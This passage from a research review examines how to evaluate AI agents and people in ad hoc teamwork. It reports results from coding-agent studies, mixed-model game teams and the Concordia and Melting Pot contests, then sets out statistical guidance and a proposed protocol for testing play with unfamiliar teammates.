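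The study, from November 2026, has 85 tasks with competing changes like these and 70 in which two separate pieces of code have to fit together. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 were:

| Arrangement | Competing changes | Pieces that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

Neither agent in the second row knew about the other, so the low scores there don't by themselves show poor teamwork. The stronger evidence is that telling the agents about each other did not help significantly, and letting them communicate recovered only a small part of the loss. They usually raised the right subjects, but often read messages too late or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Three open-weight models showed the same gap. When two agents took turns instead of working at the same time, they succeeded in about half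 of the tasks.

Both coding studies paired copies of the same model. They show that a capable programmer can be a poor teammate even when paired with a copy of itself, but they don't show whether it would work less well with a different model.

### Mixed teams in a survival game

Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues tested mixed teams in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (June 2026). In their game, ALEM, three agents explore a world, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. An agent can earn some rewards alone, but others require coordination. For example, several agents may have to strike the same target at the same moment, or one may have to finish what another has started within a short time. The game scores individual and coordination rewards separately, as percentages of the maximum.

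The researchers first tested 13 models in teams of three copies. On the hardest setting, models that earned more ordinary rewards also tended to coordinate better, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (calculated for this report). GPT-5.4 was the main exception, coming second in ordinary rewards (11.8%) but tying for tenth in coordination (4.2%). Without it, the correlation rises to 0.86. Gemini 3.1 Pro led in both ordinary rewards (13.8%) and coordination (17.5%).

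They then formed six teams of different models. The table compares each team's coordination score with the average score its three models achieved when each played with copies of itself. The scores are calculated here from the published results.

| Warrior, forager and miner | Average in teams of copies | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 | 7.3 |
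| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6 27B | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | 11.9 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 8.6 |

All six mixed teams coordinated worse than the average their members achieved with copies of themselves, although five earned more in ordinary rewards. When a task needs all three agents, the weakest may decide the result, so a mixed team could fall below the average even if its members understood each other perfectly. But this doesn't easily explain the fifth team, whose models each scored at least 8.8 with copies and only 5.0 together. Giving the same models different roles raised the score to 8.6, so the wrong division of work accounted for much of the loss.

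The mixed pairs in the maze suffered no such loss on average. One possible reason is that they could talk for as long as they needed before each step, while agents in ALEM often have to act at the same moment. Communication was very important in ALEM, where Gemini's coordination score with copies of itself dropped from 17.5 to 5.3 without messages. The evidence on mixed teams is still thin, though, because most teams played only ten games and none included a Claude model.

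Mixing models can also help if someone assigns the roles in advance. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), one model plans a task and another carries it out. GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 succeeded 76.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the best pair of copies, two GPT-5.4s. This kind of comparison favors the best mixed pair because there are more mixed pairs to choose from. Four models, for example, form 12 mixed pairs of planner and executor but only four pairs of copies. The fixed roles are also a form of pre-coordination, so these agents have less to work out than ad hoc teammates would.

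### The Concordia contest

The closest equivalent of a drop-in contest for language-model agents took place in 2024, with 25 teams. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the event. Every agent had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed only on the surrounding program, which controlled what the model remembered and how it approached a situation. This removed one large difference in ability, much as the standard robot did in the Standard Platform League.

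The agents played characters in situations such as haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, or deciding whether to join a strike. Each agent had its own interests but could usually do better by cooperating, whereas most ad hoc teamwork research assumes fully shared goals. The final tests used new situations and unfamiliar characters. In "visitor" games, the agent under test was in the minority, while in "resident" games its copies formed the majority. The visitor games resemble the 2010 procedure for ad hoc teamwork, which places one newcomer in an existing team.

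The average agent scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five were significantly better than a simple baseline agent. The organisers then had the five highest-rated agents and the baseline play with each other:

| Agent | Rank among the six in the first stage | Rank when playing each other |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 6 |
| fluffy_fluffyagent | 2 | 2 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 3 | 4 |
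| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 1 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 3 |
| Baseline | 6 | 5 |

The two rankings have a correlation of −0.14 (calculated here). Both stages involved strangers, so this doesn't compare familiar teams with unfamiliar ones. It does suggest that, at least among the leaders, success with the organisers' characters does little to predict success with other contestants' agents. The leaders were very close in the first stage. The gap in their Elo ratings, which estimate how often one player should beat another, implied that first place would do better than fifth only about 54% of the time. Differences this small could easily reverse by chance. The first-stage leader's last place in the second stage also depends on the rating method, since three other ways of combining the same results put it fourth of the six. All four methods gave the same top three, with taehun_cgcal first.

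## How to design a test of play with unfamiliar teammates

In the last stage of the Concordia contest, the agents' ranking depended on their partners and, in part, on the rating method. A designer has to choose the partners, the rating method and the number of games before play begins, and each choice can change which agent comes first.

### Choosing the teammate pool

The mix of partners in a test can alone decide which method scores higher. The agents in *ConventionPlay* sometimes depart from a partner's current convention to see whether the partner will follow them to a better one. In games where some conventions pay more than others, they scored 10–50% higher than the other methods with partners that adapt, and up to 5% lower with partners that never change. Suppose the gain is 30% and the loss 5%, and the rival method scores equally well with both kinds of partner. The new method then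 wins only if more than one partner in seven adapts, so a test that uses only fixed programs would favor the rival. If the designer doesn't know which partners the agent will meet in use, it is safer to report a separate score for each kind.

A large pool of test partners may also contain little variety. *JaxAHT* checked this with the specialists trained for each test partner. If one specialist had done well with every partner, the pool would have been no more varied than a single partner. Most specialists did better with their own partner, so the partners did call for different play.

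The minimum score in the 2010 procedure keeps out teammates that nobody could help. Setting it too high would also exclude beginners, whom many agents will meet in practice.

Entrants can tailor their agents to anything they know about the pool of test players. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) therefore let researchers train agents in any of Melting Pot's 21 games, but never with the bots that appear in the tests.

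Even when the bots are hidden, entrants can tailor their agents to particular games. A later contest based on Melting Pot had 23 teams and 51 hidden test scenarios. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond the high score* that the winner used hard-coded behaviour for particular games, and they found that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that didn't require cooperation. The organisers of the Concordia contest hid the situations as well as the other characters, which makes this kind of tailoring harder. Another precaution is to enter an agent that ignores its teammates. If it finishes near the top, as NTU RoboPAL's robot did in 2015, the test is not measuring much teamwork.

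People are the most expensive partners to test with, so most studies use artificial ones. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) points out that researchers rarely check whether the resulting agent rankings hold with people. It describes a planned study in which 100 participants will each play alone and with four types of agent. The analysis will compare each person's scores with their own baseline, so an agent won't gain from being paired with a skilled player.

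A scripted partner gives the designer the most control. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, one teammate has only fixed lines, and other models choose the next line by classifying what the tested model just wrote. Every tested model therefore faces the same problem, such as a colleague who presses for an unsafe shortcut. But the script covers only the situations its writers thought of, and it can't show whether two agents would work out a new way of cooperating.

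### Joining strangers or hosting them

A company that makes self-driving cars doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. Leibo and colleagues use this example to explain why Melting Pot has the visitor and resident modes, which the Concordia contest later used as well, and a third mode without strangers:

| Mode | Players | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor | A minority of tested agents among a majority of strangers | Whether the agents can fit in with the strangers' conventions |
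| Resident | A majority of tested agents and a minority of strangers | Whether the agents' cooperation survives a few outsiders |
| Universalization | Copies of one tested agent | What happens if everyone behaves the same way |

The main score in every mode is the average reward of the tested agents. Melting Pot can also record the strangers' rewards, which helps show whether an agent does well at its partners' expense. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the visitor and resident modes and adds roles that the agents don't know during training.

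The same agents can do well in one mode and badly in another. In a game about chemical reactions, agents trained with OPRE did well in self-play and with strangers, but badly when copies of one agent filled every place. Some of them had learned specialised jobs and relied on others to do the rest. In two other games, agents trained to maximise the group's reward matched more selfish agents in self-play but scored closer to random play in the tests with strangers. They had met only cooperative partners in training, and the strangers took advantage of them. This second failure is possible because some Melting Pot games involve conflicting interests, so it is weaker evidence about teams with a shared goal.

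For ad hoc teamwork, the visitor mode is a harder test of adaptation than the resident mode. A resident, unlike a player in a drop-in game, still has mostly familiar partners and may score well by ignoring the outsiders. Averaging scores across the two modes would hide this difference.

In five-a-side soccer, a designer could cover the whole range by replacing familiar teammates one at a time. A full team of copies has ten familiar pairs. With one stranger it has six, then three, one and none as more strangers are added. A sharp drop in score after the first replacement would suggest that the team depends on every member following the same plan. A gradual decline would be more consistent with the strangers being weaker players.

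### How many games are enough

The 3D soccer replays of 2013 show how much luck a designer has to allow for. MacAlpine and colleagues report a standard error of 0.068 goals for a typical entrant over 630 games. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of games, so the results of single games have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of

$$\sigma = 0.068\times\sqrt{630}\approx 1.7\text{ goals}$$

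After the four games played at the event, the standard error was about 1.7/√4 = 0.85 goals, which is larger than the 0.54 goals that separated third place from sixth in the replays.

If two agents each play *n* games and the results are independent, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). By the usual 5% standard, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. For a difference of *d* goals, this requires

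$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

With *d* = 0.3, each agent needs to play about 250 games. But even if one agent really is 0.3 goals better, a test of this size will detect the difference only about half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. Replacing 1.96 with 2.80 in the formula gives the number of games needed for an 80% chance of detection, which is about 500 each.

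| True difference in goals per game | Games each for a 50% chance of detecting it | Games each for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 250 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 2,200 | 4,500 |

The results in the 3D league were not independent, because all ten entrants played in every game. Two entrants on the same side get the same result, so the game doesn't help show which of them is better. When they are on opposite sides, a better result for one is a worse result for the other. To tell two entrants apart, this dependence raises the number of games needed from 250 to about 275, of which only the 150 or so with the two on opposite sides help to separate them. The same games can be used to compare all 45 pairs of entrants, but at the 5% level about two comparisons would look significant even if all the entrants were equally good.

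Part of the 1.7-goal spread comes from the line-ups, because a side with several strong players tends to win regardless of luck. Playing every line-up equally often, as in the replays, removes this source of error, so fewer games may be enough.

More games with the same few partners do not show how an agent will do with others. Suppose an agent's average result varies from partner to partner with a standard deviation of 1 goal, and single games vary by 1.7 goals around that. If the agent plays 250 games divided among 5 partners, the standard error for partners in general is

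$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2}{5}+\frac{1.7^2}{250}}\approx 0.46$$

With 50 partners and the same 250 games, it falls to 0.18. A designer with a fixed budget should usually add partners before adding games per partner.

The number of games also limits how well any other measure can appear to predict the results. In the 2013 replays, the entrants' true averages had a standard deviation of about 0.62 goals, a variance of 0.39 (calculated here). Over four games, luck adds a variance of 1.7²/4 ≈ 0.72, so only about 35% of the variance in the event's scores reflected real differences between the entrants. Even a perfect measure of drop-in ability would be expected to correlate with such scores at only about √0.35 ≈ 0.59. The rank correlation between the event and the replays was 0.54. With 100 games each, the expected correlation would rise to 0.96. Beyond that, a study of prediction gains little from more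 games and should test more agents instead.

### Finding one player's contribution

When a whole team receives one score, a good player on a weak team gets a low score. Changing the line-ups evens this out only over many games. Human judges can assess each player directly, but hundreds of games would exhaust them. Genter and colleagues recommended using the same three experienced judges for every match. They also suggested an automatic tracking system that could check where a robot stood and whether its messages were accurate.

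Another option is to replace one member of a fixed team, as in the 2010 procedure. The original member's score can serve as a third reference point. But this method needs separate games for every candidate, and it doesn't distinguish teamwork from skill.

Regression over many random teams can estimate everyone's contribution at once. Weidmann and Deming used it in their experiment with 255 people, where they predicted each team's results from its members' solo scores. There were 343 teams of three, and each person joined three or four of them. To make the teams similar in skill, the researchers ranked the people in each session by solo score, divided them into thirds, and drew one member of each team at random from each third.

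For team *g* and task *k*, the prediction has the form

$$G_{gk}=\alpha_k\sum_{i\in g}X_{ik}+\varepsilon_{gk}$$

where *X*ᵢₖ is person *i*'s score alone, αₖ is the weight of individual skill, and ε is the part of the team's result that skill does not explain. Averaging ε over the three tasks gives the team's surplus *T*, and averaging *T* over the *m* teams that a person joined gives that person's team-player score:

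$$\hat{\beta}_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{g\ni i}T_g$$

If a player's four teams have surpluses of 0.4, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the player's score is their average, 0.2. A single team would not be enough, because its surplus could be due to any of its three members or to how well they played together.

The effect of being a good team player, 0.13 standard deviations, was statistically significant. Without the correction for skill, it was 0.24, so roughly half of what a person contributed came from skill at the task. This is evidence that good team players exist, but four teams are too few to identify them reliably. The scores were positively related to how well teams solved a new code-breaking task, but the relationship was not significant in the analysis planned in advance (*p* = 0.19).

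Later studies applied the method to leaders. In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025), people who wanted to be in charge did worse than managers chosen at random. Entrants in contests with voluntary entry may likewise not be typical.

Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, tested whether AI teammates could replace the human ones. Each of 249 people led six teams of human followers and six teams of AI followers. The followers held different clues to a puzzle, and the leader had to collect the clues and decide on an answer. Leaders' scores with human and AI teams correlated at 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for measurement error. Removing the effects of individual skill lowered these correlations to 0.52 and 0.69.

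Artificial followers therefore ranked human leaders in much the same way as real ones did. The match was not perfect, and a leader's positive tone was associated with success only in the human teams. The study also tested people with AI partners, while most ad hoc teamwork research needs to test AI agents with human partners. The same design would work for this if each agent joined several human teams and several teams of artificial stand-ins. The correlation between the agents' scores in the two settings would show how far the stand-ins can be trusted.

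*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) gives another reason to measure solo skill separately. Among 667 people, those better at understanding others' perspectives did better when working with an AI system, but not when working alone.

This kind of regression assumes that members' contributions can be added together. Unless it includes terms for pairs, it would miss that a player is excellent with one partner and useless with another. The Shapley value, a method from game theory that Tešić and colleagues discuss, avoids this assumption by averaging what a member adds to every possible smaller group. But ten players form 1,024 possible groups, counting the empty one, and in many tasks a group with missing members can't play at all.

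### Average and worst-case scores

The 2010 procedure adds up a candidate's scores, which rewards a good average. But Stone and colleagues also write that a successful agent must perform well with "any set of teammates", which is a worst-case standard. The two can favour different agents:

| | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 | Partner 4 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
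| Agent Y | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

X is the better choice for a game in which an occasional failure does little harm, but Y would be better for a rescue team that can't choose its partners and must avoid a disaster.

A raw worst-case score can be meaningless if one partner plays badly with everybody. Dividing by the score of the best known partner, as in *JaxAHT*, or measuring regret makes the comparison fairer. Chance also lowers the worst-case score. Suppose an agent does equally well with 20 partners and plays 10 games with each, with the same 1.7-goal spread as before. Its lowest average will be about one goal below its true level by chance alone. A designer can avoid this by using half the games to find the worst partner and the other half to measure the score with that partner. Averaging over the worst fifth of the partners gives an even steadier result.

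### Standard play, play with strangers and the gap

An agent's score with strangers shows how useful it will be in a new team, but a low score could mean either that the agent plays badly in every team or that it plays well only in its own. Also reporting the agent's score with its own team (standard play) distinguishes these cases, and the difference between the two scores shows how much worse it plays with strangers.

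The gap between scores is misleading on its own, as results from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* show. This benchmark compares a team in which nothing goes wrong with one in which the scripted teammate causes a problem. The teammates are unfamiliar in both cases, so the results illustrate how to report scores but don't measure the effect of familiarity.

| Model | Nothing goes wrong | Teammate causes a problem | Gap |
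|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 88.1 | 59.9 | 28.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 88.9 | 45.8 | 43.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.6 | 19.1 | 45.5 |

The first two models score almost the same until a teammate causes trouble. The last two have similar gaps, but GLM-5.3 is a much better teammate in both conditions. Across all 18 models, the two sets of scores have a rank correlation of 0.89 (calculated here), even though every model lost between 20 and 47 points.

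In a competitive game, standard teams and drop-in teams should also face the same fixed opponents, because when drop-in teams play only each other, their goal differences always average zero.

### A test for a new domain

The following test could settle whether standard performance predicts drop-in performance in a new domain. The numbers are for five-a-side teams in a game with about as much luck as 3D soccer, so researchers should check them in a pilot study first.

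1. **Agents.** Recruit about 50, from as many developers or training methods as possible, and use the same version of each program throughout. With ten agents, an observed rank correlation of 0.7 is compatible with true values from about 0.1 to 0.9. With 50, the range is about 0.5 to 0.8.
2. **Solo skill.** Test each agent without teammates, as far as the task allows.
3. **Standard play.** Have each agent's own team play at least 100 games against a fixed set of opponents.
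4. **Play with strangers.** Mix the agents into teams with no two from the same developer, and have these teams face the same opponents. Give each agent at least 100 games, which takes about 1,000 games in total. Balance the line-ups and keep them secret until play begins.
5. **Visitor games.** Put each agent in the same place in a range of established teams that no entrant has seen. Include people, or stand-ins whose rankings agree with people's.
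6. **Controls.** Enter one agent that ignores its teammates, and two versions of another that differ only in whether they get in strangers' way. If the obstructive version does not score lower, the test cannot detect poor teamwork.
7. **Scores.** For each agent, publish standard play, play with strangers, the gap and the average with the worst fifth of its partners, all with standard errors.
8. **Decision rule.** Before the first game, choose the weakest rank correlation that would be useful, such as 0.5. Standard play is a useful predictor if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above this value, and it is not if the whole interval lies below. If the interval includes 0.5, test more agents. Then check whether standard play still improves the prediction once solo skill is known.
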